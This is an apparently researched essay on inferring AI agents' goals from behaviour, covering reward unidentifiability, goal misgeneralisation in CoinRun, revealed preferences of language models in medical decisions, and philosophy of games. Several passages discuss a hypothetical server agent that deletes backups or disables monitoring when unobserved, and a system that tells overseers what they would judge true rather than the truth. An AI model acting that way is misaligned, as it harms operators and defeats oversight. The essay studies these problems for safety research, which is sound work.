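The first three steps follow if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth as a conjecture. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate (for example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine) and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. If the conjecture is right, preferring simple explanations favours the absurd ones.

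The conjecture is less convincing for an agent simpler than a human. A small chess program may be little more than a search procedure and a definition of checkmate. The reasonable pair is then about as simple as the policy, and at least as simple as the absurd pairs. Language models seem closer to the human case. Buchanan and Foster found that a model's choice between portfolios can depend on which one is presented first, so a reasonable account of its preferences would have to specify when this happens and treat it as an error.

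Prediction is a better test than simplicity for some of the absurd pairs. If the observer has seen only part of the policy, a reward for "whatever the agent does" doesn't help predict the rest, and neither does the utility function built from the record of a single game. The reversed pair passes this test too, because it makes the same predictions as the original.

### Alice's call

Few people would attribute an anti-rational planner to anyone, but an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann gives an example of the same problem with ordinary motives. Alice and Bob are playing the last hand of a poker game, and Alice must call or fold. She has a full house, kings over tens, so Bob can beat her only if he holds both remaining tens. That is highly unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently.

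Alice might want the money. Or she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. She might also judge Bob's hand in either of two ways, by calculating the odds or by reading his confidence. Her best action depends on both:

| | Alice goes by the odds and expects to win | Alice goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
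| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and think from her reading of him that he has the better hand. She acts rationally on her beliefs in both cases, but her motives in this hand are opposite.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues, against economists who identify preferences with choices, that a choice reveals a preference only if we also know what the chooser believes. If the agent in the coin game trades in 10 rounds out of 100, it might care a little about the other player, or it might have wrongly calculated that trading would earn it more in those rounds.

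Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one could learn more by looking at how Alice decides. They write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who reads the code can tell the money-seeker from the admirer, provided the variables represent what they are named after. The same difficulty arises with a language model, where a researcher first has to establish what an internal state represents.

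### Adding assumptions about rationality

People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observed behaviour could supply them. For example, assuming that agents usually choose actions that serve their goals rules out the anti-rational planner.

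It is reasonable to assume something about how an agent's goals lead to its choices, and researchers could hardly infer those goals otherwise. Dennett's method of predicting a chess computer depends on a similar assumption. But an assumption strong enough to identify one reward function can also identify the wrong one. Suppose a language model keeps picking whichever option comes first, and we assume that it makes only random errors. Using the standard method, we would conclude that it values picking the first option. Researchers could account for position bias, and some do estimate preferences and particular biases together, but they still have to decide in advance which patterns to count as biases.

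Our assumptions about people also come from long experience of being people. For a trained agent, we have different outside evidence, such as which behaviour its developers rewarded. This evidence makes some goals more plausible than others, but it doesn't show whether the agent adopted the goal its developers intended or another that earned the same rewards in training.

### Changing the environment

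If Alice could see Bob's cards, her choice would be much more informative. Assuming she is rational, she would call with a winning hand if she wanted the money and fold it if she wanted Bob to win. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much a researcher can learn about an agent's goals by choosing the environments in which to observe it.

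Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises because rewards, like utilities, can all be rescaled or shifted by a constant without changing the agent's behaviour, and Amin and Singh treat this as a choice of units. Experimental ambiguity arises because a particular environment never forces the agent to choose between two states we want to rank. Each observed policy rules out some reward functions, and observing the agent in another environment can rule out more. If the researcher can freely arrange the effects of actions, a small, logarithmic number of well-chosen environments can eliminate experimental ambiguity. A reward function that is zero everywhere remains consistent with any behaviour, and Amin and Singh set it aside.

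Amin and Singh's result requires the agent to be optimal and its reward to depend only on which state it reaches. The second condition excludes $R'$ in the mine game, because $R'$ also depends on where the agent came from. Without this condition, blocking roads could not distinguish $R'$ from $R$. Suppose we block the road from the mine to the market. An agent that simply liked being at the mine would still go there, but an agent with $R$ would go straight to the market. So would an agent with $R'$, because it would earn 9 points for reaching the mine and then lose a point every round forever, which at this discount rate cancels the 9 exactly. Potential shaping preserves the best policy in this way in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

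If $R$ and $R'$ agree in every environment, they can be seen as two ways of recording the same incentives. I find this persuasive as a claim about behaviour, and it suggests that potential shaping is a smaller worry than it first seems. The danger is that someone will read the individual reward values as a list of what the agent likes.

The optimality condition is harder to drop. Amin and Singh can learn from a changed environment because they know how the agent turns rewards into actions. An anti-rational agent with the reversed reward function would behave the same way as the original agent in each new environment, so changing the environment would not distinguish the two. Inferring the agent's goal therefore requires both varying the environment and assuming some rationality.

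Another difficulty is that Amin and Singh assume an agent has the same reward function in every environment, which may not suit agents that follow instructions. If we tell an agent to finish one game with the most coins and another with the fewest, the only rewards for coin totals that fit both games are equal for every total. Using their method, we would conclude that the agent doesn't care about coins in either game. We could avoid this by making the instruction part of the state, but then we couldn't use the agent's rewards under one instruction to infer its rewards under the other. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up that also uses several tasks, aims to infer rewards that generalise to new tasks, which is closer to what we would need.

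### Using the structure of values

Goals usually depend on other goals, and this might reduce the number of plausible candidates. In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu because she doesn't want to have flu. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the agent's expected value through some further outcome $x_i$. If Miriam rates having flu at −100 and believes that vaccination reduces her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her even if $r(o)$ is zero.

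An observer who knows what Miriam wants and believes can therefore predict values that she has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx mainly wants to solve the problem of predicting such values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because scorpions threaten things that almost everyone values.

He also criticises inverse reinforcement learning for confusing means with ends, since an algorithm that observed Miriam might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. The same confusion arises in the mine game, because $R'$ moves most of the reward from selling the ore to arriving at the mine. The potential of 10 at the mine is the value of being there to an agent that wants to sell ore. A researcher who required each goal to have an intelligible place in a hierarchy would have some reason to prefer $R$.

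This helps less with the harder ambiguities. If we reverse the sign of everything an agent values for its own sake, the formula reverses the sign of everything it values as a means, so the structure fits $-R$ as well as $R$. The formula also depends on the agent's beliefs. When Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx would use prior information to decide between these, such as the fact that Ben hates anchovies. We have a lot of such information about people, but an AI agent's basic values are usually what we are trying to find out.

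### Measuring beliefs separately

The poker problem would be easier if we knew what Alice believed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what language models believed when making medical decisions. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases from four domains: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying.

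For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the condition was present. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a logit model to find the penalties for a false negative (a missed illness), a false positive (a false alarm) and a deferral that best explained its decisions. As with other logit models, only the ratios between these penalties are meaningful.

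The probability matters because it determines what a decision implies about costs. Leaving deferral aside, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose illness when

$$p \times c_{FN} > (1-p) \times c_{FP}$$

An agent that diagnoses illness when it believes the probability is 20% must treat a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it instead believed the probability was 50%, the same diagnosis would only require it to treat a missed illness as worse than a false alarm.

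Yamin and colleagues then counted how often each model's decisions matched those implied by its stated probabilities and the fitted costs. They also asked the models to report their own costs, both for the domain in general and for particular patients, and scored those the same way.

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
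| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The models' self-reports often gave missed illness much more weight, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. In the diabetes cases, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched the weights fitted to them 98.6% of the time and never matched the weights it reported.

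The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these decisions. High scores can also be easy to get where the models almost always deferred, as they did in some conditions, because a very low cost of deferral explains constant deferral whatever costs the model assigns to missed illnesses and false alarms. Even so, a gap of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is hard to attribute to fitting alone.

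It is harder to tell whether the stated probabilities were the beliefs behind the decisions. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. But systematic errors could matter more. If a model consistently stated a probability of 20% but acted as though it were 50%, the method would overestimate how much weight the model gives to missing an illness.

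There is some evidence of a problem like this. When Yamin and colleagues put each model's own stated probability into the decision prompt, consistency rose to between 85% and 100%, but the fitted costs changed substantially and the models became more likely to decide. Repeating a probability that the model was already using should have changed very little. They also supplied probabilities estimated from the patient data and predicted how much this would improve the decisions if the model's costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26), but the correlation was 0.75 when they let the costs change.

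Yamin and colleagues take this to show that stating a probability changes a model's effective preferences. But the models may not have been using their stated probabilities until the prompt included them, in which case the earlier cost estimates partly measured beliefs. As with Alice's call, the decisions fit either account.

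## What does behaviour in one environment reveal about behaviour in another?

Two goals that lead to the same actions in one environment can lead to different actions in another. The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A small neural network controls the character and earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

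The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves and earned the same points, so nobody could have told from an agent's play which it had learned.

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. An agent that just gets stuck there has failed in a different way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well, and they don't require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it. Saying that the CoinRun agent has the goal "go right" therefore means only that it behaves as if it had that goal.

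The same behaviour also fitted "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran on through it all 114 times that it got there. Training also used a critic, a second component that estimates how many points the agent will go on to earn. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of one system had picked up different goals. "Go right" didn't fully describe the agent's behaviour either, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

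Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described, where the agent never meets a situation that separates two goals.

### What later experiments found

The goals an agent might have learned often form a spectrum. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It collected more shields than an agent trained on the longer episodes, but fewer than one that always preferred shields would have. In another case, which involved no reinforcement learning, they showed Gopher, a language model,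 ten examples of asking a user for the values of two unknown variables before doing some arithmetic. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknown variables, it still asked for the value of 6.

It can be hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour and traced it to the colour channel through which the agent had learned to detect its target. It also reported that about 1 in 500 agents were outliers in how they learned to solve the task.

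Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape mattered more than colour to agents' choices in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score and using the logit formula to predict choices from differences in score. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

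This result is surprisingly orderly, because the agents had only ever received rewards for reaching a single goal object. Brown and Young could also predict much of the behaviour from the order of training. For example, goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and swapping the stages could change an agent's final preferences a lot. So behaviour outside training isn't arbitrary, at least in small mazes, and a researcher who knows an agent's training history can predict some behaviour that can't be inferred from its behaviour in training alone. But an agent's preferences in a new environment can be coherent and still differ from the ones its developers intended.

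There has been some progress on preventing goal misgeneralisation. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent jumped up and down forever at the end of the level, with the coin to its left. Another agent, which kept learning from the new levels without receiving rewards there, generalised correctly. A low score in a new environment might only mean that the agent has become incompetent, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures how well the agent does on the suspected proxy goal and on levels where the proxy and intended goals agree.

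### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

In all these experiments, the agent's goal was in doubt. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how well an observer could predict an agent whose goal was known. They make three main assumptions:

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to give the highest average utility $Y$, a number between 0 and 1 that the observer can also measure.
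2. Its choices follow from an internal causal model. For each variable, such a model has a rule that sets its value from other variables and from hidden factors. To work out what happens if someone forces a variable to a certain value, the agent replaces that variable's rule and keeps the others.
3. The agent is grounded, meaning that it is right about the effects of each of its possible decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

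The causal model only has to describe the agent's decisions accurately. Bellot and colleagues make no claim about how the agent actually works inside.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to cure as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects the disease. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The system is then used on patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a target level. Only types 1 and 4 have that level naturally.

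Here are two causal models the system might have. I call them pro-A and pro-B, after the treatment each favours once the second drug is in use.

| Patient type | Before the second drug | With the second drug, pro-B model | With the second drug, pro-A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target level) | B works | B works | B works |
| 2 | B works | Neither works | A works |
| 3 | A works | B works | A works |
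| 4 (target level) | Both work | Both work | Both work |
| 5 | Neither works | B works | A works |
| Success rate of A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Success rate of B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit everything the observer could see before the second drug arrived, however many patients the system had treated. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. But nobody has seen how the other three types respond at the target level, and the models predict different responses. So if two systems both aim to cure patients, the one with the pro-B model will prescribe B and the one with the pro-A model will switch to A.

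### What an observer can rule out

An observer may still be able to say what the agent won't do. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can prove that there is at least one decision the agent would not consider best under any model compatible with its observed behaviour. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

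Their first theorem covers changes that fix some variables $\mathbf{Z}$ at values $\mathbf{z}$, as the second drug does. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the information the agent has when it decides. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some decision $d^*$ and some alternative $d$,

$$\frac{m_d\,r_d}{r_d+1-q_d}-\frac{m_{d^*}\,r_{d^*}+1-q_{d^*}}{r_{d^*}+1-q_{d^*}}>0$$

Here $q_d$ is the share of cases under decision $d$ in the original environment in which the variables had the values $\mathbf{z}$. $r_d$ is the share in which they had those values and the agent's information was $\mathbf{c}$, and $m_d$ is the average utility in those cases. In the other $1-q_d$ of cases, the variables had different values, so the data don't show what would have happened at $\mathbf{z}$. The left-hand fraction is the average utility of $d$ if those unseen outcomes were as bad as possible, and the right-hand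 fraction is the average utility of $d^*$ if they were as good as possible. The observer can therefore rule out $d^*$ when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for $d^*$.

The medical system has no information about individual patients, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment B cured everyone who naturally had the target blood pressure, which is 40% of all patients, so its worst case is 0.4. Treatment A cured half of such patients, so its best case is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. B's worst case minus A's best case is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. The same calculation for ruling out B gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out B either.

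The agent's choices barely affect the formula, because every term describes what follows from a decision and none depends on how often the agent made it. Given the three assumptions, an observer who tried both treatments personally would learn as much as one who watched the agent for years.

### Other assumptions, other bounds

Bellot and colleagues repeat the calculation under several other assumptions. In each case, the observer can rule something out only if the number is above zero, and −1 means the data provide no constraint.

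| What the observer assumes | Minimum advantage of B over A | Minimum advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent has its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of real cures as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but 90% of patients will be at the target level | −0.55 | −1 |
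| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, and nothing else is known | −1 | −1 |

The row about the agent's own measure of health shows that an unknown goal adds to the uncertainty. Even a proxy that closely tracks real cures widens the range, and if the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the measured utility, every action remains possible. In CoinRun, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly in training, but the coin had always been at the right-hand end. By the theorem, an observer couldn't have ruled anything out once the coin moved, even if they had known the agent's goal.

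Other assumptions narrow the range, such as the assumption that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. In its simplest version, patients who naturally have the target level are representative of everyone, and the agent should expect A to cure 50% of patients and B to cure all of them. The observer could then predict that the agent will choose B. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version, which still tightens the original bounds.

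It also helps to watch the agent in several environments where some of the variables have already changed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an encouraging result by Richens and Everitt. If an agent with a known utility does nearly as well as possible after every change to a single part of its environment, its responses determine an approximate causal model, and the model's error vanishes as the agent's performance approaches the best possible. However, this requires a great many environments. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) finds that an agent's policy isn't enough to identify every transition in its environment, and that the main difficulty is often rare transitions and bottlenecks, which may well be the ones a safety researcher cares about most.

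### What the agent thinks about fairness and harm

People may also want to know how an agent regards its own decisions, such as whether it thinks a decision is unfair or harms someone. Bellot and colleagues state in their introduction that we can't determine either from behaviour alone, but their theorems fully support this only for one kind of fairness.

On that account, a decision is fair to someone if it would have led to the same expected utility had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. An observer can infer nothing from the agent's behaviour about what it thinks would have happened in that imagined case. The observer can therefore never rule out that the agent considers its decision perfectly fair, or establish that it considers the decision even close to fair. The result doesn't extend to every definition of fairness. Behaviour does partly constrain the agent's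 beliefs about direct discrimination, which compares outcomes when the group changes and everything else stays fixed.

An agent's behaviour also partly constrains what it can believe about the harm it does. Bellot and colleagues say that a decision harms a patient if the patient would have done better under some default decision. Before the second drug, A cures 40% of patients and B fails for 40%. Given those rates alone, a system that gives everyone B instead of A can consistently believe that it harms anywhere from none to 40% of them, but no more. Two agents with the same record can therefore hold very different beliefs about how much harm they do.

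### Do the assumptions suit language-model agents?

The assumption that the agent's utility is known is the hardest to accept for a language model. Post-training combines many kinds of feedback, and the prompt can change the objective from one task to the next. In the coin game, a researcher who treated coins as the agent's utility would have assumed what they were trying to infer.

The idea that agents have an internal model has more support. Bellot and colleagues cite a language model that developed internal representations of the board when trained on moves in the board game Othello. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent able to generalise to a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts randomly. *General Agents Contain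 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, which brings the result closer to language-model agents. But an agent that has a world model may not always act on it. A language model that changes its choice when the options swap places isn't maximising expected utility, at least over the options as its observers describe them.

Grounding is plausible for an agent that has learned by trial and error in the environment where we observe it. It is less plausible for a language model in its first hour in an unfamiliar sandbox, because the model's beliefs about the effects of its actions come mostly from text. Bellot and colleagues also point out that their causal models exclude feedback loops, and that developers might train an agent never to take harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. The bounds would then be too pessimistic, because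 the agent would avoid some actions that the observer can't rule out.

Researchers could ask the agent what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave verbal behaviour out of their analysis, noting that what a model says may not match what it does. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show that training can't be relied on to close this gap. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather and can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine. An honest system and one that says whatever the developers would judge to be true can give identical answers throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing directly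 whether a model's preferences carry over to new tasks, but only for the tasks they test.

### Can partial bounds rule out dangerous acts?

A safety researcher may not need to predict exactly what an agent will do. It could be enough to show that the agent won't delete the backups or disable its monitoring, and Bellot and colleagues present weak predictability as this kind of guarantee. I think this is the best case for their approach, but the theorem provides the guarantee only under a demanding condition.

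Suppose the new condition $\mathbf{z}$ was equally common under both decisions in the original environment, with frequency $q$, and the agent has no other information. The inequality then simplifies to

$$q \times (\text{success rate of } d - \text{success rate of } d^*) > 1 - q$$

where both success rates are for cases in which $\mathbf{z}$ held. The difference between them can't exceed 1, so $q$ must be above one half. No success rates whatsoever could have made the medical system predictable, because only 40% of patients naturally had the target blood pressure. At the rates in the example, the share would have had to be above two thirds.

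Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers, and the worrying condition is that nobody is monitoring it. During testing it was unmonitored 5% of the time, and in those periods a routine repair always got the job done while deleting the backups never did. The worst case for the repair is 0.05 and the best case for deleting the backups is 0.95, so the researcher can't rule out the deletion. If the agent had been unmonitored 80% of the time, the figures would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the researcher could rule it out.

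These bounds cover every causal model that fits the data, including very strange ones, such as a model in which deleting backups becomes useful only when nobody is watching. An act may therefore be unlikely even if the bounds don't rule it out. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their results assign no probabilities to the different models. A researcher who did assign them could draw stronger conclusions, but the probabilities would have to come from somewhere other than the agent's behaviour.

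The more practical option is to make the worrying condition common during testing, much as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in some of their training levels. For the server agent, that means giving it long unmonitored periods in which to learn what its actions do. The researcher can then apply the theorem with a high $q$, provided the agent believes it is unmonitored and still has the goal the researcher attributes to it.

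## Does playing to win show that the player values winning?

An agent's goal is easiest to infer from its behaviour if the agent has the same goal everywhere, but people's goals often change with the situation. A chess player can spend an evening trying to trap a friend's king, then stop caring about it when the game ends. Philosophers of games have tried to work out what such a player wants. Their answers matter to anyone who infers values from behaviour in a bounded task, whether the agent is a person or an AI system.

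### What a player accepts

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) argued that playing a game has four elements: a goal, means of achieving it, rules, and what he called the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for a game. In a marathon, the goal is to cross the finish line before the other runners. Suits called this the prelusory goal, because one can describe it without mentioning the game. In golf, it is to get a ball into a hole in the ground, and in mountain climbing, it is to stand on top of a mountain (New Statesman, 2019). The permitted means in a marathon is running the course, and the rules forbid easier means, such as taking a taxi. Someone with the lusory attitude accepts these rules because they make the activity possible.

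Suits also defined playing a game more briefly, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". This is probably too narrow to cover all games, since some storytelling games don't seem to involve obstacles, as C. Thi Nguyen points out in *Games and the art of agency* (2019). But the definition fits races, sports and most board games, which are the games people play to win.

On Suits's account, marathon runners' struggle to reach a particular spot doesn't show that they value being there for its own sake. If they did, they would take a taxi. Similarly, Nguyen observes in *Games* that basketball players don't return to the court after hours with a ladder and spend the evening passing the ball through the hoop. It is less obvious whether players value winning. The lusory attitude doesn't settle this. Someone who wants an Olympic medal more than anything else also accepts the ban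 on taxis, because nobody can win a race without running it.

In Suits's account, a trifler accepts a game's rules but not its goal, a cheat accepts the goal but not the rules, and a spoilsport accepts neither. *Cheats might break the rules, but spoilsports throw them away completely*, a column on Suits's categories, contrasts cheats and spoilsports with the regular player, who recognises both rules and goals.

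Elijah Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, describes a chess player who is in effect a trifler. He arranges his pawns and rooks in a pattern because it looks pretty. His moves can all be legal, but an observer who assumes that he wants checkmate will conclude that he is terrible at chess. This is the confusion between goals and competence that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Cheating reveals more about what a player wants. Someone who takes a taxi in a marathon presumably wants the medal or the fame, since she has skipped the running. But an honest runner might want the medal just as badly, so we can't infer from her honesty that she doesn't care about winning.

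### Achievement play and striving play

Nguyen separates the goal of a game, what the player aims at during play, from the player's purpose in playing it. In achievement play, the player wants the win itself or what it brings, while in striving play, the player tries to win for the sake of the struggle. For example, Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. He tried to beat her in each game, but he had no particular interest in being someone who beats his wife at racquetball.

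Achievement and striving players can each play for love or for gain. An achievement player may value winning for its own sake or for the prize money, and a striving player may enjoy the struggle or put up with it for the exercise. One person can also have both motives, as when someone plays poker for money and for fun.

Nguyen uses the term "disposable end" for a goal that a player takes up for the length of a game and then drops. In one of his examples, friends open a new board game and learn from the rules that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them cared about green tokens before, but during the game a small difference in tokens can make them sweat. Afterwards, they sweep all the tokens into a plastic bag.

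Achievement players also lose interest in the tokens once the game ends. Their lasting interest is in winning, which might take green tokens tonight and checkmate tomorrow. Striving players are unusual because even their interest in winning is temporary. Losing interest in the tokens therefore shows that a player has no lasting desire for tokens, but the player may still have a lasting desire to win.

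Nguyen's main evidence that striving play exists is what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if you try to win and most fun when you fail. In Twister, players contort themselves on a mat and try to keep their balance, and the funniest part is when everyone collapses in a heap. Falling on purpose spoils the joke, but a player who only wanted to stay up would be disappointed by the collapse. Since people try hard to stay up and are still delighted when they fall, they must be able to aim at success without valuing it in any lasting way.

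Nguyen only needs to show that striving play is possible, and the argument does that. The Twister example doesn't show how common striving play is in games where failure isn't funny. A chess player who loses and says it was a good game might be a striving player or might just be polite.

### Does the player only pretend to want to win?

Twister players' movements suggest that they do want to stay up, though a sceptic could say they only pretend to. Nguyen compares them with a con man who pretends to love a millionaire in order to marry for money. The con man does whatever will best convince his victim, even if that means destroying the victim's confidence, so he acts differently from someone in love. A Twister player has no such hidden aim. She puts her foot wherever it will keep her upright, even if another position would make her look more determined.

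In a subtler version of the objection, the player imagines wanting to win and becomes immersed in what she imagines. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, argues that Nguyen hasn't refuted this version. The two sides agree about the player's moves, her racing heart and her indifference to winning outside the game, so it is unclear what evidence could decide between them. Camp herself thinks the wish to win is real while it lasts. The dispute matters little for inferring lasting values, because on both accounts the striving player doesn't value winning beyond the game.

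### Why the two kinds of player look alike

A striving player plays for the struggle and doesn't ultimately care who wins. Nguyen argues that she can't let this affect her moves, which would mean that her moves don't reveal it. If she kept her purpose in mind during a chess game without a clock, she would have reason to put off checkmate, because it would end the game. In a close contest, she would have reason to avoid a devastating move that made the rest too easy.

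A friend of Nguyen's had a ten-year-old son who played Monopoly with his father. Whenever his father was about to lose, the boy offered him free cash so that he could bankrupt him again. This would ruin the game for most adults, because they would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing, and could never become fully absorbed in the contest.

A striving player can therefore have the struggle she wants only if she puts that purpose out of her mind and treats winning as if it mattered for its own sake. Nguyen relates this to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism, that people can't get pleasure by aiming directly at it. Similarly, someone who climbs to relax won't relax by thinking about relaxation, but may by concentrating on the next hold.

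Effort, skill and frustration during play are therefore poor evidence of what the player values. Achievement players and striving players are about equally likely to produce a hard-fought game, so watching more such games would add very little. Even hours of practice don't identify an achievement player. Nguyen notes that chess and Go become more interesting as players improve, which gives striving players a reason to train too.

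Players sometimes reveal more about what they value. The boy's loans showed that he would rather keep playing than win and end the game. But an absorbed striving player doesn't make such moves, and she is the player an observer would most easily mistake for someone who values winning.

### What players do away from the game

Nguyen gets around this by looking at decisions players make when they aren't playing. He imagines that he and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball, and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept. Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and less enjoyable. He also thinks that refusing makes sense only if striving play is possible.

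The example is persuasive but doesn't rule out other explanations. He might refuse lessons out of kindness to his wife, or because he doubts they would help. He might also value only wins against an equal opponent, which would make him an achievement player with high standards.

In *Games Unlike Life*, Nguyen (2023) gives a more controlled example, although he doesn't present it as a test. A player finds a strategy guide for a game he often plays with friends. If he reads it secretly, he will win more often, but the games will be less fun. If everyone reads it, the games will become more complex and enjoyable. A striving player has reason to share the guide, while someone who mainly wants to win has reason to hide it. Laziness can't explain the choice, because the guide takes him as long to read either way. A sense of fairness could still explain sharing, since a player might badly want to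 win but think that secret study is wrong.

The player's choice of opponent helps show whether they value winning, because openly challenging someone weaker is fair. A player who just wants to win should look for weak opponents rather than the equals who would offer a struggle. This test fails for a professional whose wins count only against strong opponents, so an observer needs to see several such choices.

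Nguyen also considers what players do to their opponents before a game. During a game, he often tries to exhaust opponents by making their positions complicated. But it would be strange to wear out a friend beforehand by asking her to explain Hegel's ontology and pretending not to understand, though this might work well if he had a lasting wish to beat her. He has heard of tournament poker players who try to unsettle their opponents away from the table, and he explains this by calling them achievement players.

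What a player gives up for a win is also informative, but can be hard to interpret. University of Tulsa's *On Being a Poor Sport* retells an example of Suits's in which a racing driver finds a baby on the track. He can swerve off the course and lose the race, or run the baby over and win. He runs it over. Suits apparently thought the driver was still playing a game, because he kept to the rules to reach the goal. If Suits was right, someone can play a game properly whether he would give up everything for the win or almost nothing.

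The driver may value winning above a child's life, or he may have been so absorbed in the race that he never considered leaving the track. Ferrero (2021), in *Games and The Fluidity of Layered Agency*, says that absorption normally has circuit breakers, which make people abandon what they are doing at once in an emergency. The driver would probably be horrified afterwards if his circuit breaker had failed, but he might feel no regret if he had made the trade knowingly.

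Stopping a game because it isn't serving its purpose reveals much more than stopping for an emergency, since either kind of player would leave the room for a fire alarm. Nguyen imagines starting a game of Charades to help awkward guests mingle, but finding that it makes them bicker. He would end the game, and winning would come to seem pointless to him. An achievement player who was ahead might also stop for the guests' sake, but would feel that he had given something up.

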